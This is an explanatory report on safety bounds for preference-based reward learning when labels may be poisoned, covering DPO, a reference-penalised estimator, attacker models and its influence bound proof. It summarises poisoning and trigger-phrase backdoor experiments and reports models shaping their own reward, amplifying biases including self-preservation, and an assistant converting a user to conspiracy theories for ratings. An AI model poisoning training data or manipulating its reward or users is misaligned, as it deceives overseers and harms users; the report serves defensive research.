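# Safety bounds on reward learning when preference data may be manipulated

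## Learning a reward from comparisons, and holding it near a reference

Reward learning from preferences trains an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. A person compares two outputs and records which is better. A statistical procedure uses many such records to fit a reward function, which scores every possible output, and further training pushes the system toward outputs with high scores. ChatGPT is the best-known system trained this way.

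The procedure assumes that the records are accurate, so anyone who can falsify some of them can shift the reward and, through it, the behaviour of the finished system. A safety bound is a theorem that limits how far the estimated reward can move when at most a given number of comparisons are false. A simple way to obtain one is to fix a reference reward before seeing the data and penalise the estimate for moving away from it. The penalty reduces the influence of true comparisons as well as false ones, and much of the theory quantifies the tradeoff between learning from accurate data and resisting manipulation.

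### From choices to scores

Nearly all of this work starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The model gives the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

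The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance.

Real preferences need not follow this rule. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies when the Bradley-Terry model fits. One sufficient condition is that the data-generating process draws the winning and losing responses to a given prompt independently of each other. When the model does not fit, the paper shows that training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, a standard measure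 of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Fitting the scores means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss. For a comparison in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.05 when the reward puts the winner three points ahead, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 3.05 when the winner is three points behind. As the winner falls further behind, the loss grows by roughly one unit per point and never faster. A single record, however wrong, therefore has only limited influence on the scores, and the bounds depend on this.

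Most of the theory also assumes that the reward is linear. A fixed map $\phi$ describes each prompt and response by a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y).$$

Only the weights $\theta$ remain to be learned. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, explain that $\phi$ might be a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They add that in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, training could also change the features, so a fixed $\phi$ is a simplification. Keeping $\phi$ fixed makes the loss convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum, and comparison $i$ enters the loss only through the feature difference $v_i = \phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$. Reversing a label changes $v_i$ to $-v_i$.

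Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences. Learning can therefore aim only at the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes.

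In the linear model, a feature that is the same for both responses, such as the length of the prompt, cancels out of every $v_i$, so it could carry any weight. The same is true of any direction orthogonal to all the feature differences in the dataset. A second problem arises if the same response wins every time, because the loss then keeps falling as the gap in scores grows, and no finite estimate is best. Zhu and colleagues deal with both problems by assuming that the weights sum to zero and that the length of $\theta$ is capped. They also measure error with the average of $v_i v_i^\top$, a matrix that gives no weight to directions in which the data contain no comparisons. Their guarantee therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the behaviour whose reward matters. Penalizing distance from a reference handles the same two problems without a hard cap.

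### Two routes from comparisons to behaviour

A language model is a policy: given a prompt, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response. The older route from preferences to a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into four stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, then gather preference data, then fit a reward to those data, and finally train the policy against the reward. In the last stage they look for the policy that maximises

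$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood after the first stage. The number $\beta$ is the KL temperature. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one lets it chase the reward.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and reweights them by the exponential of the reward:

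$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it, and their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is the second route. Solve the last equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

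The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model ignores such terms. Put this expression into the logistic loss and $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for the trained policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}\right).$$

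Training on it needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The trained policy still defines an implicit reward for each response, equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy.

DPO is in current use. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses two training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which both run supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Much of the judging in OLMo 3's DPO stage was automated, with a GPT model judging 125,000 of the pairs. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, the habit of siding with the user, more than doubled during DPO. Nobody had set out to teach this habit, so training on preference data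 can produce behaviour that the data's makers did not intend, even before an adversary manipulates the data.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, developers often skip preference tuning for agents and for reasoning tasks whose answers a program can verify. The bounds therefore matter most for qualities that a program cannot check.

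### The penalised estimate

Given $n$ comparisons and a reference reward with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the central estimator is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma\big(\theta^\top v_i\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 .$$

The first part favors agreement with the data, and the second penalizes squared distance from the reference with strength $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate depends only on the data, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. For any positive $\lambda$ there is exactly one minimum, because the penalty curves upward equally in every direction. In directions where the comparisons contain no information, the estimate stays at the reference.

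The penalty $\lambda$ affects how the reward is learned from the data, while $\beta$ affects how the reward shapes behaviour. In DPO, $\beta$ cannot replace $\lambda$, because if one response always beats another, the unpenalised loss keeps falling as the ratio of their probabilities grows, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The formula also has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that before seeing any comparison the designer believes the true weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, with variance $s^2$ in each direction. By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights after seeing the data minimise

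$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma\big(\theta^\top v_i\big) + \frac{1}{2s^2}\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2,$$

and dividing by $n$ gives the estimator above with $\lambda = 1/(n s^2)$. A strong penalty amounts to a confident prior belief. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, treat the version centred on zero, and prove that the Gaussian prior makes the estimate unique and quick to compute.

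Centring the prior on something other than zero is an old idea in language processing. In *Adaptation of Maximum Entropy Capitalizer* (2004), Chelba and Acero adapted a program that restored capital letters so that it would work on broadcast news. The program had been trained on 20 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, but they had at most about 70,000 words of broadcast news to train on. They centred the prior on the newspaper model's weights. A very small prior variance left those weights almost unchanged, while a larger one let the news data change them more. At a well-chosen variance, the adapted program made 20 to 25% fewer errors than the old one. Chelba and Acero chose the variance by trying several values on held-out news text, which a designer who suspects the data may not be able to do.

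In a recent version from robotics, *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) write the reward as a prior reward plus a learned correction. They derive a penalty on the size of the correction, applied to the reward values rather than the weights, but in practice they replace it with a function that squeezes the correction into a fixed range. The prior may be a hand-written rule, a reward coded by a language model, or one inferred from demonstrations.

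The Bayesian reading does not fit a fixed $\lambda$. A prior belief has a fixed variance, so the matching $\lambda = 1/(ns^2)$ shrinks as data accumulate, and enough evidence eventually overrules the prior. A designer who worries about manipulation may still prefer to hold $\lambda$ fixed, because an attacker who controls a given share of the comparisons controls more of them as the dataset grows. The drawback is that even honest evidence can then never fully overrule the reference.

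Papers differ on whether they sum or average the loss over comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) sums the DPO loss before adding the penalty, while *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) averages it. The two conventions describe the same estimator, but with $n$ comparisons the summed version needs a penalty $n$ times as large. The experiments in the second paper set $\lambda = 0.001$ with 160,000 training pairs, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 160$ in the summed convention. Comparing the two values without converting them would lead a reader to badly misjudge the strength of the penalty. In this report, $\lambda$ refers to the averaged version unless stated otherwise.

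### The same penalty inside DPO

In DPO the penalty falls on the weights of a policy, so its effect on the reward takes a short calculation. Theorists usually assume a log-linear policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y')}} .$$

Let the reference policy belong to the same family, with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Taking logarithms of the two policies and subtracting gives the implicit reward:

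$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})^\top \phi(x,y) - c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ collects the two normalising sums. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Log-linear DPO is therefore equivalent to a linear reward model with weights $w = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$. The implicit reward is zero for every response when the policy's weights $\theta$ equal $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and moving $\theta$ toward $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ moves the implicit reward toward zero.

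This clears up an apparent mismatch in Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, who analyse the two routes side by side. Their RLHF learner pulls the reward weights toward zero, and their DPO learner pulls the policy weights toward those of the reference policy. Measured on the reward, these are the same pull. Only the strength differs, because

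$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

When $\beta = 0.1$, a given $\lambda$ penalizes the implicit reward 100 times as strongly as it would in a direct reward fit.

Choosing zero as the reference reward means trusting the reference policy as it stands and requiring evidence from the data for any further preference. This is a sensible default if that policy behaved well, but a poor one if preference training was supposed to correct it. A designer who trusts some other reward, with weights $w_{\text{ref}}$, can instead centre the DPO penalty on $\theta_{\text{ref}} + w_{\text{ref}}/\beta$.

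### Movement and distance from the truth

Write $\theta^*$ for the weights that describe people's true preferences, $\hat\theta_{\text{clean}}$ for the penalised estimate on honest data, and $\hat\theta_{\text{bad}}$ for the estimate after someone has altered part of the data. The total error splits in two:

$$\lVert \hat\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta^* \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \hat\theta_{\text{bad}} - \hat\theta_{\text{clean}} \rVert + \lVert \hat\theta_{\text{clean}} - \theta^* \rVert .$$

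The first term on the right is the movement that bad data cause, and an upper limit on it is an influence bound. The second is the fidelity error, which remains even if every record is honest. Yang and colleagues make a similar split in their defence paper, separating the defence's own bias from the part of the attack it fails to remove. They compare against what ordinary DPO would learn from clean data, so their analysis leaves out any gap between that result and people's real preferences.

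A case with a single weight shows how the two terms behave. Two responses are compared 100 times and the better one wins 90 times, which matches a true score gap of 2.20. An attacker then reverses 20 of the wins, leaving 70 in the data. Setting the slope of the penalised loss to zero gives $\sigma(\theta) + \lambda(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}) = p$, where $p$ is the recorded share of wins. The solutions for a few settings are below, with each figure rounded separately.

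| Penalty $\lambda$ | Reference $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ | Estimate, clean data | Estimate, altered data | Movement | Fidelity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.88 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.10 | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.02 | 1.84 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The strong penalty cuts the movement from 1.35 to less than 0.2 with either reference. With a reference of 2, which is close to the truth, the estimate from the altered data is only 0.36 away from the true gap. With a reference of zero, it is 2.04 away, which is worse than the 1.35 that the attacker achieves without a penalty.

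## Who can manipulate preference data, and what the theory lets them do

The attacker in the last example could reverse 20 of the 100 labels and do nothing else. Real manipulators may have more or less power than this, and a bound holds only against the kind of manipulation its proof covers.

### Ways into the data

Preference data often come from people the developer never meets. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can sign up as an annotator on a crowdwork site, create fake accounts, infect users' devices with malware, or pay annotators to lie. Each method takes money or effort, so the paper assumes the attacker can change only a limited number of labels. Screening the answers offers limited protection because a strange preference may be sincere, and there is no correct answer to check it against.

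An attacker can also manipulate preference data through the training software. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, note that many developers rely on open-source toolkits, one of which had more than 8 million downloads. A tampered toolkit could alter the dataset after the developer has inspected it. Because the toolkit handles every record, it could change many labels as easily as a few, so a bound that assumes only a few labels are changed would guarantee little.

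### What the attacker may change

The simplest formal attacker flips labels. In their paper on defences, Yang and colleagues let the attacker swap the winner and loser in any set of at most $K$ comparisons. The prompts, responses and dataset size stay the same. The defender sees the altered data and knows an upper limit on $K$, but does not know which labels are false and has no clean comparisons to check against. The bounds cover every possible set of $K$ flips, so the defender does not need to guess the attacker's goal.

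Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, express the budget as a fraction. Their attacker reads the dataset and then sets the labels of at most a fraction $\epsilon \le 1/2$ of the comparisons. With $n$ comparisons, the two budgets are equal when $K = \epsilon n$.

An attacker who injects data adds new comparisons and leaves the existing ones unchanged. In the model of Nika and colleagues, this attacker fully knows the learning procedure and can find a pair of responses with any feature difference $v$ the attack requires. They also consider the extreme case where the original dataset is empty and the attacker writes all of it. Yang and colleagues note in their paper on attacks that an attacker who flips labels has fewer options, because they can use only the comparisons already in the dataset.

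Statisticians usually let the attacker replace whole records, and they distinguish attackers by what they know. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, give the standard definitions:

- Under Huber contamination, each record has probability $\epsilon$ of coming from a distribution that the attacker chose in advance. Chance decides which records are bad.
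- Under oblivious contamination, the attacker fixes $\epsilon n$ bad records before seeing the honest ones, and may coordinate them with each other.
- Under strong corruption, the attacker reads the whole honest sample and then replaces any $\epsilon n$ records with anything.

Papers do not use the names of these corruption models consistently. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) say they assume Huber contamination, but their attacker inspects the data and then rewrites up to $\epsilon n$ records, including both options and labels. By the usual definitions that is strong corruption, so their guarantee covers a stronger attacker than Huber contamination allows.

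The budgets differ too. Huber's model puts no firm limit on the number of bad records, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. It fixes only the expected number, at $\epsilon n$. This can matter a good deal in a small dataset, but it hardly matters in one of 100,000 comparisons, where at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the number of bad records will nearly always fall within 300 of 10,000.

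A guarantee against strong corruption also covers injection. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes that an attacker who can replace records can imitate one who only adds them. The attacker imitates $m$ additions to $n$ honest records by replacing $m$ records in a set of $n+m$ honest ones. The reverse does not hold, because an attacker who can only add records cannot remove any.

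How much an attacker gains by seeing the data first depends on the task. Canonne and colleagues report that estimating the average of a high-dimensional Gaussian takes about the same number of samples whether or not the attacker has seen the data. But when the dimension is very large, the number of samples needed to test whether that average is zero grows with $\epsilon^2$ if the attacker sees the data and with $\epsilon^3$ if not, so secrecy helps the defender. The attacker's advantage comes from seeing the data rather than from deleting records, because it remains when the attacker may only add records. Canonne and colleagues also give evidence that this advantage disappears when the test has to run in reasonable time. Fitting a reward is an estimation problem, which suggests that keeping the comparisons secret would help little against an attacker who can write whole records.

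The last human manipulator is an annotator with a stake in the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models each annotator as having a private reward with weights $\theta_i^*$. An honest annotator's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with those weights, while a misreporter's follow it with different weights $\tilde\theta_i$. The misreporter wants a policy that scores well on their private reward and doesn't seek damage for its own sake. The natural budget here is a number of people, which can be converted into a share of labels. If $k$ annotators each supply the same number of comparisons, one of them controls $1/k$ of the dataset, which can be enough to do serious harm in the worst case.

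### One dataset, several manipulators

Suppose a travel assistant can give a plain answer, a vague one, or one that promotes a particular hotel. Five people make four comparisons each, two between the plain and the promotional answer and two between the plain and the vague one. The plain answer beats the promotional one 8 times out of 10. Without a penalty, the estimated gap between them is $\ln(8/2) = 1.39$, and the other ten comparisons have no effect on it.

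Someone wants to close that gap with a budget of 10%, which is two of the 20 records. The rows for random noise and Huber contamination show average counts and the gap those counts imply.

| Source of bad data | What changes | Wins for plain | Wins for hotel | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 8 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Random noise | Each label flips with probability 0.1 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.05 |
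| Injection | Two new comparisons | 8 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Huber contamination | Each record has a 0.1 chance of becoming a win for the hotel | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| Label flips | Two chosen labels | 6 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Strong corruption | Two chosen records | 6 | 4 | 0.41 |
| One misreporter | Up to four labels from one person | 6 | 4 | 0.41 |
| The model itself | The quality of its own answers | 2 | 8 | −1.39 |

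A flip has more effect than an injected record because it takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. Unlike flipping, however, injection can affect parts of the reward that the dataset doesn't cover, which the table does not show. For example, the dataset contains nothing about restaurants, so no honest evidence would counter two injected comparisons of restaurant advice. Without a penalty, those two comparisons alone would determine that part of the reward. With one, only the pull toward the reference would limit their effect.

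Under Huber contamination, the number of corrupted records varies by chance. With 20 records, there is a 12% chance that none is corrupted and a 13% chance that four or more are, which is at least twice the nominal budget. The misreporter's row assumes that the misreporter would honestly have chosen the plain answer both times and now always chooses the hotel. Someone who lies by following a false reward would still sometimes give the honest answer.

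In the last row, nobody lies. The model writes its promotional answers well and its plain answers badly, so the annotators reasonably prefer the better-written promotional answers, and the manipulation uses none of the budget.

### Why random noise is easier

Annotators make mistakes without any wish to mislead. The usual model of this, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adopt, flips every label independently with the same probability $\epsilon < 1/2$. If the true share of wins is $p$, the recorded share is on average

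$$\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p .$$

Noise of this kind pulls every share toward one half but never past it, so with enough data the better answer stays ahead. A learner who knows $\epsilon$ can also solve for $p$ and undo the damage. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a corrected form of DPO has an error of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. A 10% flip rate multiplies the error by 1.25 and a 40% rate multiplies it by five, but in either case more data drives it to zero. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the labels can put all of the false ones on the same side, and collecting more data at the same rate of corruption does not wash them out.

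Correcting for noise can help an attacker. To protect privacy, some systems randomly flip labels at a known rate, so that no single record reveals what a person thinks. If the rate is 20% and the true share is $p$, the recorded share is $0.2 + 0.6p$. An attacker who changes 6% of the labels after the flipping moves the recorded share by six points, and the correction divides by 0.6, which increases the error to ten points. If the attacker acts before the flipping, the noise shrinks the change to 3.6 points and the correction restores it to six. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally, for both RLHF and DPO, that corruption is harder to handle when it happens after the flipping.

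### What poisoning experiments found

In 2024, Wu and colleagues ran an early test of attacks on reward models, in which the attacker could only flip labels and tried to promote or demote particular outcomes. On safety data for the 2023 language model LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded nearly every time. In simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendation, the attacks often needed to flip between 1% and 10%. None of the defences they tried worked consistently. An attack with a narrow goal can succeed even if the reward barely changes overall, so a bound on the total change is useful only if it is smaller than the reward gaps the designer wants to protect.

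In *PoisonBench*, a broader study, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 21 open-weight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on tampered preference data. In one test they altered 3% of a dataset so that the model would mention a chosen company or political topic whenever a preset phrase appeared in the prompt. The share of answers with the mention rose by 82 percentage points in the most susceptible model, averaged over four targets, and by less than one point in the least susceptible. Without the phrase, most of the models behaved almost normally. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others.

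In a second test, 5% of another dataset was altered so that the phrase would make answers worse in one respect. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58%, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12%.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of the data that was altered, from 0.01% to 5%. The logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly linearly with that share. For Llama-3-8b, their fitted line implies that each additional percentage point of altered data multiplied mentions of Tesla by about four. In the previous section's formula for the best policy, probabilities depend on the exponential of the reward, so a modest change in reward can produce a large change in behaviour. The formula would produce the pattern Fu and colleagues found if the reward for a mention grew in proportion to the altered share.

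PoisonBench also shows that a remedy for random noise does little against an attacker. Fu and colleagues attacked the helpfulness and harmlessness of Llama-2-7b, using the same dataset as in the test with company and political mentions. The average attack success was 30.0 with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with the noise-corrected method of Chowdhury and colleagues. It was lowest, at 22.7, with IPO, a different training loss.

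The choice of which records to alter can matter as much as their number. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared random with deliberate selection of records from a dataset of 42,537 comparisons. This study too used a trigger phrase, and GPT-4 rated how harmful the resulting Llama 2 7B model's answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings after five passes through the data were as follows.

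| Share of data altered | Random positions | Chosen positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 212 well-chosen changes had roughly the same effect as changing 4% of the data at random. This is compatible with the finding that seeing the data helps an attacker little in estimation, because Huber's attacker decides what the bad records contain, while the random attacker here had to work with whatever records chance supplied. An attacker limited to existing comparisons gains much more from being able to choose among them.

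Without a trigger phrase, the attack was far weaker, and altering 25% of the data at chosen positions had about the same effect as altering 50% at random. As expected, models were easier to poison with a low KL temperature $\beta$, which lets training move them further from the reference policy.

Adding a trigger phrase to a prompt changes the record's features, so a bound for $K$ label flips does not cover the experiments with triggers. A bound for replaced records covers them if it limits the size of the features.

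Entezami and Naseh tested the tampered toolkit with two small reward models. Flipping every label on hate speech, the target topic, cut accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% in one model and from 66.7% to 63.4% in the other. They report flips as a share of the comparisons on that topic, so their figures don't give a value of $\epsilon$. Accuracy is also a poor way to detect this kind of attack, since it can leave most of the dataset untouched.

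All of these experiments used small models that are now at least two years old. PoisonBench found mixed results on model size, so the experiments are poor evidence about whether today's largest systems would be more or less vulnerable to the same share of bad data.

### Honest labels on a model's own answers

Developers often collect comparisons between answers generated by the model they are training. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that the model can then influence its own reward, even without an outside attacker or false labels.

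Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor answers did not. The model then answered 5,120 prompts four times each. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair. Only the best answer contained the word in 41% of the pairs, and only the worst answer did in 0.1%. When humans judged the answers, the results were similar, at 36% and 1.3%.

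When two answers differed in little else, GPT-4.1, the judge, chose the one without the word 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with the word higher 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. Drawing 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised it from 20% to 60%, and the same procedure amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and a tendency toward self-preservation.

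The bias did not grow when Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the word and quality, but even a weak link tripled it, from 11% to 33%. The preference data could also spread the bias to models that had never learned the link, raising the rate from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing the reward model with an independent, unbiased one did not help the original model, because its biased answers were actually better. Reward models designed to resist such errors slowed the growth of the bias, but quality improved much less.

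An influence bound does not measure the damage in this case, because all of it is in the fidelity error. Every label is what an honest annotator would have recorded, so $K = 0$ and the bound correctly gives no change in the estimate. Suppose, in the linear model, that the winner always has one more unit of quality and one more unit of the unwanted word than the loser. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. A penalty centred on zero splits that sum equally, so a unit of the word earns as much reward as a unit of quality. With any other reference, the difference between the two weights stays the same as in the reference. A good reference can therefore help here, though for a different reason than with false labels.

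Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces a link strong enough to matter. Sycophancy increased during OLMo 3's DPO stage, but that result does not show that the model's influence over its own data caused the increase.

### When the system changes the person

A deployed system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change in response to what the system does. In one example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would score this at −100 at first but at +100 once converted. If the assistant maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time, over more than two steps, its best plan is to convert him. No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions,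 because he would at first want the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories and, once converted, would want it always to.

Bob's later ratings are sincere, so a budget for false labels would not count them. An influence bound can still hold for a dataset that contains them, because it compares two estimates without using the true weights $\theta^*$. The fidelity error depends on $\theta^*$, so it has no definite value until someone decides which of Bob's preferences, earlier or later, are the true ones. Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways of making that decision. Each either rewarded some influence that people would object to or was so cautious that doing nothing was the only acceptable action in many situations.

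## How a penalty toward the reference limits the damage

The influence bound for label flips is a short formula. Let $B$ be the greatest length of any feature difference $v_i$, and let an attacker flip a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels. The penalised estimator then satisfies

$$\lVert \hat\theta_{\text{bad}} - \hat\theta_{\text{clean}} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon B}{\lambda}.$$

The penalty limits how far a flipped preference label can move the minimum of the loss, and doubling the penalty halves that limit. The proof is that a flip changes the slope of the loss by only a limited amount, and the penalty ensures that a limited change in slope moves the minimum only a limited distance.

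### What one flip does to the loss

The gradient of a loss is the vector of its slopes, and it is zero at the minimum. For a single comparison with feature difference $v$, the logistic loss has gradient

$$-\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top v)\big)\,v .$$

A flip replaces $v$ with $-v$, which makes the gradient $\sigma(\theta^\top v)\,v$. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one leaves exactly $v$, because the two logistic terms sum to one. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same vector at every value of $\theta$. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues prove this identity for log-linear DPO, where the shift is $\beta v$, and give the matching result for linear reward models.

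Another way to put it is that the loss after the flip equals the loss before it plus $\theta^\top v$. Flipping a set $A$ of $K$ labels thus adds a sloping plane, $\theta^\top s$, to the averaged objective, with

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A} v_i .$$

The plane tilts the objective but does not change its curvature. The length of $s$ is at most $KB/n = \epsilon B$. An attacker reaches this maximum only if all the flipped comparisons have feature differences of length $B$ pointing in the same direction, because flips in different directions partly cancel.

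The length of $v_i$ is the same whichever response won. Yang and colleagues point out in their paper on defences that a defender can therefore calculate, before training, how much each flip could matter without knowing which labels are false. When most comparisons are between similar responses, adding up the $K$ largest lengths and dividing by $n$ gives a tighter limit on $s$ than $\epsilon B$.

If the reward is a neural network instead of a linear function, a weaker form of the identity still holds. The shift is then the difference between the gradients of the two rewards. It usually changes as the weights change, so the same false label can have a larger effect at one point in training than at another. The loss is also no longer convex, so the second half of the proof does not apply.

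### Why a limited tilt gives a limited movement

A function is $\lambda$-strongly convex if it curves upward in every direction at least as sharply as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ does. The logistic loss is convex but may be almost flat in places. The penalty has curvature $\lambda$ everywhere, so the penalised objective $F$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex however few comparisons there are. For any two points $a$ and $b$, strong convexity implies

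$$\big(\nabla F(a) - \nabla F(b)\big)^\top (a-b) \;\ge\; \lambda \lVert a-b \rVert^2 .$$

Take $F$ to be the objective on clean data, $b$ its minimum $\hat\theta_{\text{clean}}$, and $a$ the altered estimate $\hat\theta_{\text{bad}}$. The gradient of $F$ is zero at $b$. At $a$ it is the altered objective whose gradient is zero, and that gradient is $\nabla F(a) + s$, so $\nabla F(a) = -s$. Writing $\Delta = a - b$ for the movement gives

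$$\lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \;\le\; -s^\top \Delta \;\le\; \lVert s \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert ,$$

and dividing by $\lambda \lVert\Delta\rVert$ leaves $\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \lVert s\rVert/\lambda \le \epsilon B/\lambda$.

This step is older than preference training for language models. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of it to protect privacy. A trained classifier can leak information about a person if that person's record changes it noticeably, so they calculated the most that one record could change the classifier and added enough random noise to hide the change. Their result requires a strongly convex penalty, which excludes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The estimator uses squared distance because it meets this requirement.

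The proof does not use probability, so the bound holds for any dataset, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators, and even if an attacker reads every record before choosing which to flip. It also holds for any reference that the data cannot influence. A reference far from the truth gives the same limit on movement but increases the fidelity error.

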